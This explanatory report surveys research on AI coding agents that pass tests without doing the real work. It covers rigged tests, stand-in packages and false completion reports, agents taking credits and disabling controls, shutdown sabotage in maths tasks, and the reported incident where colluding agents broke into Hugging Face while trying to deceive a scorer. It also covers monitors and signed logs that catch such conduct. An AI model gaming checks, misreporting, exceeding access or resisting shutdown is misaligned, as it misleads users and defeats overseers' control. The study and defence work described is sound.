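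| An accepted gamed solution, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A gamed solution that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The sentence about acceptance was enough to start the gaming. In a comparison with an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 agents gamed the task. In the choice model, the sentence raises the expected reward for a rigged solution because the agent learns from it that only the visible tests count. The exit was always available but evidently became much less attractive.

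A teammate's gamed solution may encourage gaming by suggesting that the team tolerates cheating and by showing how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. Agents often mentioned in their reasoning that the solution had been accepted, and cancelling the acceptance after an audit reduced copying. But many agents also copied rejected solutions, and when Vaid removed the labels but kept the sentence about acceptance, 74 of 84 agents still gamed, compared with 81 with the labels. Seeing honest teammates fail also raised gaming from none to 14%, perhaps because it suggested that honest work would not pass.

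Seeing an accepted cheat could affect how an agent handled its next job. On a second problem in the same conversation, whose record was empty, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat gamed again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting a fresh conversation for each job may limit the carryover.

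Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' work. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and no submission had an "accepted" label. Among agents with a neighbour who cheated, 44% also cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. The behaviour did not always persist, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

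Warnings from honest teammates reduced gaming if they came early enough. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents gamed. That number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after two warnings. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still gamed after a warning. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It never gamed the task, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the spread of gaming depends on the model as well as the team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the high rates show how easily gaming can spread more than how often it would start.

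### Deterrence, disclosure and a record of the work

Vaid's agents gamed the tests despite an explicit ban, whereas a similar ban nearly ended Sonnet 5.5's gaming in Ghosh's study. The two studies used different models, and Ghosh's agents worked alone, with no example to copy and no statement that passing the visible tests was enough. A ban that works on a lone agent may stop working when that agent joins a team that has already broken the ban.

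Ghosh also checked whether agents that knew they were being recorded would cheat somewhere else. Ghosh told one group of agents that their session was recorded but a second, private tool was not, when in fact both were. These agents gamed 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 for agents told only about the recording and 24 for agents told nothing. None of the four used the private tool to write its special case. This rules out a complete return to the rate among agents told nothing, though the study could easily have missed a smaller shift.

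Asking the agent directly was surprisingly effective. After 55 gamed tasks, Ghosh asked for a final report on what the agent had changed and anything the user should know. The agent disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it unprompted in any of their 52 cases. An agent might be less open in a report meant to impress a customer, but asking takes the shop owner almost no effort.

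A language model that read the reports also identified all 55 cases, while fixed rules applied to the record of the agent's actions caught only 27. The language model flagged 5 of 202 passes on the unaltered tasks as well, but these flags had some basis, since three of those agents had fitted their code to a faulty test and the other two had tried to download software. Detection is harder in larger projects. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In some of the cases they missed, the model had given a plausible excuse, as when Opus 4.1 appealed to backward compatibility.

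Ghosh's other safeguard was a log of every command, signed by a program outside the agent's workspace so that later changes would be detectable. This log exposed the temporary edits to the test file. In a demonstration with scripted agents, one agent deleted the evidence of a stolen password from its own transcript. A simple automated judge that read only the transcript missed the theft, but the signed log still showed it. Ghosh then gave Sonnet 5.5 the chance to alter its transcript in 40 runs, and it never tried. It does not seem to have noticed the opportunity, so these runs are weak evidence of what an agent would do if it noticed.

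### From impossible tasks to ordinary work

Impossible tasks measure what an agent does when it has no honest way to pass, but they don't show how often that happens in practice. If 2% of the shop owner's jobs had contradictory tests, and her agent gamed half of those and none of the others, she would see gaming in 1% of jobs. In the escalation study, agents gamed almost none of the problems with sound tests, so a rate of 54% or 76% on impossible tasks could still mean a very low rate overall.

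The escalation study's own average of 23.6% needs similar care. Its researcher first screened 14 models and kept the eight that gamed at least 8% of the faulty problems. Rates on individual problems ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%, and there were only nine problems, so a different set of problems could have produced a very different average.

Impossible tasks also cannot show whether bounding a task causes gaming, because open-ended mandates have no equivalent for comparison. They are better suited to comparing safeguards on the same work, such as a locked test file or an option to end the job.

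Agents also game tests on ordinary tasks. Three of Ghosh's agents wrote their code to fit the faulty test in one of the original LiveCodeBench tasks, which are meant to be solvable. Zhong and colleagues read some of the passes their monitors had flagged on unaltered tasks, which had correct solutions. Most were real cases of gaming, including edited tests and code written for particular inputs.

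## Passing the tests while missing the purpose

Suppose the shop owner has a second shop and asks for a payment form that both shops can install. The agent builds the form directly into the first shop's checkout page. It does not change the 40 tests or write special cases for them. All 40 tests pass and the first shop's customers can pay, but the second shop has nothing to install.

### A library that nothing used

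In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a job very much like this. The agents had to take an interactive data table written in one web framework, React, and rebuild it in another, Angular, with the working original to copy from. The new table had to be a library, a package of code that other developers can install in their own programs, and the instructions ruled out delivering it only as a demo. The agents ran on GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

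A set of 222 tests checked behaviour such as sorting rows and resizing columns, and a correct table passes them all. Because the tests had to click on something, they ran on a demo page that displayed the table. The agent built that page. It was given the names of the tests that failed but could not read their code.

Some agents had no access to the tests. Others could run them any number of times, with a prompt that described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". A third group could run them under a looser prompt without this warning. Each model made three attempts under each condition.

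| Model | Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs with some tested behaviour only in the demo's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
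| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without the warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

For the last column, Ma and colleagues inspected the code for four parts of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven runs, the demo page had its own code for at least one of these parts. The library sometimes lacked that part and sometimes had a version that the demo never called. One GPT-5.5 agent put everything in a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library.

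To confirm that the library parts that looked unused really were, Ma and colleagues replaced them with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing to the score. When they made the same change to an Opus library that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed. Across the study, the tests still passed after each of the 12 unused parts was replaced, but some failed after each of the three working parts was disabled for comparison.

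The tests also helped a lot. In four Opus runs, the library itself did the work and scored 222, compared with an average of 177 for the Opus libraries built without tests. The only GPT-5.5 agent with access to the tests that delivered a fully used library never ran them, and it scored 161. An owner who took the tests away would therefore get real libraries, but with 33 to 74 missing behaviours. However, none of the four Opus libraries that scored 222 included the file needed to publish it as a package or any tests written by the agent, whereas all three Opus libraries built without the tests had both.

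Three runs per condition are too few to show how much the warning helped. Opus kept to the library in all three runs with the warning and in only one without it, but the looser prompt also left out other guidance. The difference between the two models could also be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating, because the tests were sound and the agents passed them honestly. But one GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew what it was leaving out. Several final messages described a complete library that the code did not contain. It is unclear from the logs whether the agents knowingly oversold their work or had honestly lost track of where they had put the code.

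All 18 jobs were bounded deliverables. Without the tests, the job ended when the agent judged the library complete. The unused libraries appeared only when the agent could also run the tests, so a bound alone does not explain them. However, only agents that used the tests needed a demo page, so only they had an obvious second place to put the code, which weakens the comparison. Ma and colleagues reply that any competent developer would try out a library on such a page. They may be right, but separating the effect of the tests from that of the demo page would require another group of agents that had to build a demo and had no tests.

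### Features that work one at a time

Tests that check each feature separately can also miss the purpose. The checkout page might accept discount codes and gift cards, then fail when a customer uses both. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure on 30 programs that agents had to build from scratch, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

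For each program, the agents could run tests of individual features, and held-out tests checked the same features in combination. The written description already required the combinations to work, so the held-out tests added no requirements. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates. On one database task, an agent passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. It had written separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

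The gap grew with program length. For every tenfold increase in length, the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. The longest programs were about nine times as long as the shortest but had about the same number of visible tests, an average of 54 compared with 53. Having fewer tests per line may therefore account for much of the growth.

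Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, but much of it looks like honest failure. An agent that fixes every fault it can see will do better on the visible tests than on the held-out ones, even if it isn't trying to cheat. When the researchers read samples of the code, they found few deliberate exploits and many features that did not work together. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, as one would expect if the cause is lack of skill.

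In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed every test in a standard suite of more than 900 programs. On the SpecBench tests for compilers, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisors had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

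In an extreme case of deliberate exploitation on the same task, one agent wrote a "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run discarded the real compiler because the fake had a higher visible score. An owner who asks for several attempts and keeps the one with the highest visible score could also end up choosing a fake over a real solution, even if no agent preferred the fake.

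Gaps like these also appear without a pass mark. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, where a faster program always scores higher. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster on its own but did not speed up the training of the AI models that used it. The gap between visible and real success widened from 26 points after 10 rounds of changes to 58 points after 100. The tasks differ too much from the 30 SpecBench programs for a direct comparison, but an open-ended score did not protect the owner here. It also gave the agents a reason to continue through all 100 rounds.

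### Standing in for what is missing

Sometimes the agent lacks something it needs to do the job. For example, the card processor might give its software package only to registered merchants, and the agent has no account. The agent can write a stand-in that uses the same function names and approves every payment. The tests pass, but the shop can't take any money.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied this behaviour in agents that prepare a computer to run someone else's software. The test projects needed a package that the agents could not legitimately get, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent made a replacement package or changed the tests. Two published systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, each ended with passing tests in 15 of 16 runs and reported success in most of those runs.

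Matter then built a simpler agent to find out what would stop this. Asking it to report whether the tests passed, instead of asking it to make them pass, had no effect. It fabricated the package in all 24 runs under either wording. Other measures worked better:

| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus runs that fabricated | GPT-5.6 Luna runs that fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
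| A tool for reporting problems | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against gaming | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| The tool and a policy that also banned stand-in packages | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| A ban in the main instructions, with an order to stop and explain | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The same ban and order, plus the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In the escalation study, a reporting tool reduced gaming even without a policy, but here the tool alone had no effect. Adding a general policy helped Luna, but Qwen fabricated the package in every run until a rule explicitly banned doing so. One reason may be that developers often write stand-ins for use in tests, so an agent may not see them as gaming. Even an explicit ban did not always work. In an earlier run on SetupX, an agent quoted the rule and then decided it was only "providing the missing dependency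 that the project requires".

Giving the models a way to end the job also mattered. With the ban in its main instructions but no reporting tool, Qwen mostly stopped fabricating, but in 13 runs it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. When it could end the run by filing a report, it did so in 15 of 16 runs. Having this option did not make either model give up too easily, since both always completed a comparison project that was possible to set up.

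The same measures eliminated fabrication in SetupX after Matter changed how the agent called its tools. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still ended with passing tests. The number fell to zero only when Matter also replaced the system's prompt and stopped the system from reminding the agent after every step to pass the tests. This suggests that constant reminders to pass a check can cancel out the effect of an honest exit, although the new prompt differed in other ways.

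These counts include every run in which the tests passed, so an agent that built a stand-in and plainly told the user would still count as having fabricated the package. Such disclosure matters because an owner who knows about a stand-in can replace it. The samples are also small and cover only two impossible projects and two models.

In another case from Matter, a project needed a secret key that was not in its files. The agent searched for the key and tried to guess it. When that failed, it invented a key and changed the test to accept it. As a trade-off between gaming and power-seeking would predict, the agent faked the key instead of obtaining the real one, but it had tried to obtain the real one first.

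### Is the agent at fault, or the check?

Luo and colleagues looked for unearned passes, which do not reflect the ability being tested, in 3,810 successful attempts on five benchmarks. They counted passes with evidence of deliberate gaming separately from the rest. Adding up their counts, with each task counted once for every model that passed it, gives this picture:

| Benchmark | Tasks passed | Confirmed gaming | Other unearned passes |
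|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing and extending software) | 458 | 138 | 35 |
| MCP Atlas (using online tools) | 1,937 | 9 | 52 |
| SWE Atlas TW (writing tests) | 312 | 15 | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 559 | 22 | 6 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 125 | 12 | 17 |
| Total | 3,391 | 196 | 117 |

About 9% of the passes were unearned, and agents had demonstrably gamed about three-fifths of those. But most of the gaming occurred on SWE-bench Pro. On the other four benchmarks combined, 58 unearned passes involved confirmed gaming and 82 did not.

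In one of these other passes, the agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one. In another, the agent opened an article's web page and got only the introduction, then claimed that the article directly supported its answer. The agent probably invented that claim, but Luo and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to exploit a weakness in the grading. Some passes in this category may be gaming that left too little evidence to identify. Luo and colleagues also treated every pass as legitimate unless they found a reason not to, so both counts are probably low.

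The mix of gamed and other unearned passes also varies by model. On the same 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex gamed 2 and had 29 other unearned passes, while GPT-5.6 Sol gamed 71 and had 2 others. GPT-6 Astra passed 96 of the tasks. It gamed none, but 4 of its passes were unearned for other reasons. Among the Anthropic models, the share of passes that involved gaming also rose and then fell, from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1, on the tasks that Luo and colleagues compared. Much of the gaming was copying the solution from the project's saved history. Luo and colleagues did not equalise access to that history or to the internet, so the fall may partly reflect a change in access.

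A flawed check fails good work more often than it passes bad work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents found 27.4% broken, and a review by software engineers found 34.1%. Tests that let incomplete work through were the most common complaint in only 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent-led review, and 9.4% according to the engineers, so the estimate doesn't mean that 30% of passes are unearned. In most of the other broken tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, or the description was misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

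Tests that fail good work also make gaming more attractive, because solving the task honestly may not be enough to pass. This may partly explain why SWE-bench Pro had so much gaming, although its exposed solutions also made gaming unusually easy.

### What reviewers reject

Human reviewers reject many changes that pass tests. In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the held-out tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready for the project to accept. Those four needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, while the original human work had averaged 1.3 hours per task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting.

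In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, along with human changes that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

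Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, while others broke another part of the program or did not fix the reported problem. The agents in both studies could not see the tests and so could not have written code to fit them, which means the rejections mostly show what tests don't cover. The models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best, so current models may do much better.

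### The price of held-out tests

SpecBench shows how much held-out tests can reveal, but writing them takes work. Zhao and colleagues needed 2,783 of them to go with 1,779 visible tests.

Keeping tests hidden can also be difficult. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task that was repaired to block the route an agent had used to reach protected material. A readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the files, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Repeating the original exploit had not revealed this problem, so the owner of a hidden test also has to let new agents try the task.

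Blocking access can make honest work harder too. In another repair, Luo and colleagues cut off the internet for three models that had been downloading the description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. The models then made three attempts each, and only one of the nine succeeded. If honest work becomes that unlikely to pass, any remaining way to game the task becomes more attractive.

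An agent that can run a test can tailor its work to it, even if the test's code is hidden. In *Building to the Test*, one agent ran the hidden tests 114 times, and every result showed which behaviour to add next. The shop owner therefore has to choose whether to use a given test to guide the agent or to judge its work. She can keep a separate set for the final decision, but that set becomes less independent each time she reports a failure from it and asks for another try.

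She could instead show the agent harder tests from the start. When Zhao and colleagues added combinations of features to the visible tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Extra tests help when the agent can do the work but doesn't know that it matters.

Held-out tests must also test the right thing. A new program that installs the library would have exposed the unused libraries, whereas another hundred tests of sorting and resizing on the agent's demo page would not. Ma and colleagues wrote a separate program for each of the six libraries built without tests, because every agent had organised its library differently. An owner could avoid writing separate programs by fixing in advance how other programs will call the library, but then she has to design that part herself.

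### The price of human acceptance

A person can notice faults that nobody thought to test, but careful review takes a lot of time. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to turn experienced maintainers' judgement into a reusable check. More than 20 maintainers wrote criteria for 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They tried to pass their own criteria with deliberately bad work, then wrote a different valid solution to check that the criteria accepted it. Cognition, which built the benchmark and sells its own coding agent, reports a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but it has not released the tasks. This much work can make sense for a benchmark that will test many models, but not for one checkout page.

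Reviewers also apply standards that the user may not share. One FrontierCode task required all warnings to go through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the change failed the criteria because a later edit to the function could break it. A customer would never notice the difference, but it would matter to someone maintaining the program for years.

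A strict reviewer can push an agent towards gaming by rejecting good work. In the earlier example with a pass worth 100, honest work earned 70 because it passed 90% of the time. If reviewers accept only 68% of good work, as METR's maintainers did with the human changes, honest work earns 48, while gaming still earns 60 if it passes as often as before. With the same costs and penalties, honest work is then the better choice only if gamed work gets past the reviewer less than 83% of the time.

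The owner can get much of the benefit with little effort by asking whoever runs the second shop to install the payment form and take a payment with it before she accepts the work.

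## When agents seek access and resources to pass a check

An agent can edit a test or invent a missing package using only the files and commands it already has, but tampering with some checks requires more access. Suppose the shop owner keeps her 40 tests on a locked server, and two of them contradict each other. The agent can't pass honestly, and it would need access to the server to rig the tests.

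### Seven office jobs

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues measured how often agents take forbidden shortcuts on bounded work. Each of their simulated jobs has an official procedure and a shortcut, which the instructions do not mention but the agent can find. Ten models did seven jobs in eight versions, three times each, for 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 (66.3%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

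The versions differ in one respect at a time:

| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with added language about existential stakes | 3 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it does not help | 1 |
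| Rules forbid the shortcut and the official route is blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical had no effect. One possible reason is that, in the resource model, making the page a hundred times as valuable only doubled the amount of resources worth gathering. Another is that calling success critical in a prompt may not make an agent value it more.

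The 5.1% is not a rate of power-seeking. In 18 of the 86 cases the rules allowed the shortcut, so the agent stayed within its permissions. The shortcuts also differ in kind:

| Job | Shortcut | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall | Move another team's credits | Resources |
| Submit a training job before a deadline | Use a higher-priority account assigned to someone else | Access and computing time |
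| Save a training run before cost controls end it | Disable those controls | Continued computing time for the run |
| Finish an analysis before its machine goes out of service | Tamper with the shutdown, or forge the submission | Freedom from shutdown, or an unearned pass |
| Continue a software release during maintenance | Override the maintenance block | Freedom from a restriction on the work |
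| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions | Influence on later sessions |
| Get a ledger through an audit | Move tokens into a restricted reserve | An unearned pass |

The first two are clear cases of acquiring resources or access. Tampering with the shutdown of the machine the agent is working on is the clearest case of shutdown resistance. Disabling the cost controls also interferes with a shutdown, but it protects the training run rather than the agent. The budget shortfall, software release and analysis jobs produced 73 of the 86 cases. Of these three jobs, only the budget one is purely about resources. In three of the analysis cases, a later review of the records found no real shortcut.

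The same review, which language models carried out, found that in 74 of the other 83 cases the agent had tried the official route first. In 69, it had opened a document setting out the rules before it broke them or used the shortcut. In one blocked version of the budget job, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after using the official tools. It took the credits from another team and wrote that Finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the job unfinished.

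Power-seeking and overselling sometimes occurred in the same run. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved", and in another job it reported that it had submitted a valid analysis, although the official submission had not succeeded. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches between what a model reports and what happened do not establish deliberate deception.

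Giving the models an honest way out helped here, as it had with gaming. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated the three high-rate jobs with the official route blocked, and took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When filing a report of what was blocking them counted as completing the job, they took the shortcut in only 4 of 18. A reminder of the policy and an explicit rule in the prompt each reduced the number to 4 as well, but with the report, the owner also learns about the problem. In one run, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro filed its report only after it had overridden the maintenance block and finished the release.

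### Shutdown in the middle of a maths task

Instrumental convergence also predicts that agents will resist being switched off. In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research had models work through a series of short maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow a shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did this, but less often.

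Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. In DeepMind's version of the experiment, the model had to submit its answers at the end, but the shutdown would come first, so complying meant failing the assignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. This exaggerates its resistance, because DeepMind counted any other next step as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early. When the instructions said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%.

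The researchers then told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under these clearer instructions. DeepMind concluded that the resistance had come from ambiguity about which of two conflicting orders took priority, and that the experiment offered little evidence of a drive to survive.

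Some of the models' reasoning supports this. In a third of the non-compliant runs without advance warning, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that getting past the shutdown was part of the puzzle. With the warning, non-compliance was rarer, but this possibility appeared in 89% of the non-compliant runs.

A reader of DeepMind's post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that an agent that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following the logic of instrumental convergence, and that a clear instruction may outweigh that logic without removing it. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing between avoiding shutdown because it would interfere with the current task and a general tendency toward self-preservation. The experiment fits the narrower behavior and gives little evidence about the general tendency.

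The narrow form is enough to cause trouble on bounded work, but it should disappear once the owner accepts the work. This is consistent with DeepMind's control experiment, in which all three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. But Gemini also complied every time before submission if the instructions were clear enough, so the bound was not the only thing that could make a model comply.

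The exact wording matters a lot. Palisade also clarified its instructions, but the resistance persisted in some cases. DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than DeepMind's own. The shop owner should therefore tell her agent explicitly that an order to stop overrides the checkout job, but she should not assume this instruction will work on every model.

### The Hugging Face incident

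In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on narrow, bounded tasks broke into another company's systems. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and the tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

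In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of these agents communicated with each other without permission. The researchers trace the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and asked others for ideas. Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained control of parts of its production systems and obtained private code.

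Each of these agents had a single string to find, not an open-ended mandate, and the instructions allowed only one way to get it. Many could not succeed that way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. The office jobs showed the same pattern on a far smaller scale.

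#### What the agents were looking for

In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. But Wijk and colleagues, writing later, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had itself taken part in the attack, made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. The two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might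 reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it. Still, the investigators' account rests on about 1,300 transcripts and explains why agents continued after they no longer needed the answers.

They no longer needed them because, within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. Submitting it would have earned a pass. But the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Their instructions also warned that other approaches would fail. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this second check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

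This is evidence for the claim's third proposition, that protecting against one risk increases the other. The agents could have gamed the actual check without touching Hugging Face, but they sought more access because they believed the check was harder to game than it was. A check that really was that hard to game could have had the same effect on agents with impossible tasks. This doesn't mean owners should use weak checks, since the alternative to a stronger check here was many false passes. But strengthening a check without dealing with impossible tasks can push agents from gaming that needs no extra access to gaming that does.

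#### Risks that only some agents would take

Agents on the message board often weighed risks in the way the resource model suggests. One had planned an experiment on the scorer that might have helped it pass. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, so it dropped the plan. Another agent, which believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, agreed to sacrifice its run for an experiment, reasoning "own utility maybe already near zero".

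Other behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to complete one bounded task. Agents shared discoveries that could not improve their own results, and some described this as altruistic. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 showed an interest in helping their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

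Cooperation also weakened the limit that a bounded task places on an agent's need for access. That need should end when the agent's task ends, but hundreds of other agents still had tasks to finish, and new agents kept arriving. An agent that wanted to help all of them still had a use for access after finishing its own task.

Most agents knew that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined it. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and others that avoided particular actions, such as emailing a real person under false pretences. They found no agent that tried to alert a human.

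#### Unusual conditions

Several features of the test made an attack more likely than it would be in ordinary work:

- OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and turned off other safeguards, because it wanted to measure the most they could do.
- Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to join the message board.
- OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, so one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others. The 1,200 that communicated were a small minority of the total.
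- The tasks were about breaking into software, so the agents already had both the skills and a reason to think about attacks.

The last of these cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI found similar behaviour on ordinary jobs when it reviewed earlier training runs. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. It spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to break into one of its few tools to get online. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time on a site that offered no way to set one. It gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Both jobs were bounded, and each agent lacked something it needed to finish.

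Kahn and Forlini (2026) add in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the unreleased model had also escaped its test environment during other work, though without entering another company's systems. We can't tell from this how often a typical agent would do the same. OpenAI also didn't give a matching group of agents an open-ended score, so the incident can't show whether the bound made an attack more or less likely. It does show that a narrow assignment is not enough to keep power-seeking low.

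### Agents told to maximise profit

Agents with open-ended mandates are the natural comparison. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as it can. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a study in which Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung worked with Andon Labs to test 20 models. Each agent started with $500, found its own suppliers and dealt with customers. Some worked alone, and others competed in groups of four.

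The agents invented company policies to avoid giving refunds and agreed with competitors to fix prices. Three formed a cartel, which broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade misconduct. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) also examined the competitive version and found no instructions about deception or collusion in the 52 archived requests its researchers could search.

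Much of this is cheating for money, such as refusing a refund to keep a few dollars, and not an attempt to gain control. Price fixing comes closer to power-seeking because it gives the colluding sellers control over a market. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a clearer case, in which Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The plan had no natural stopping point because a dependent competitor would remain useful for as long as the business ran.

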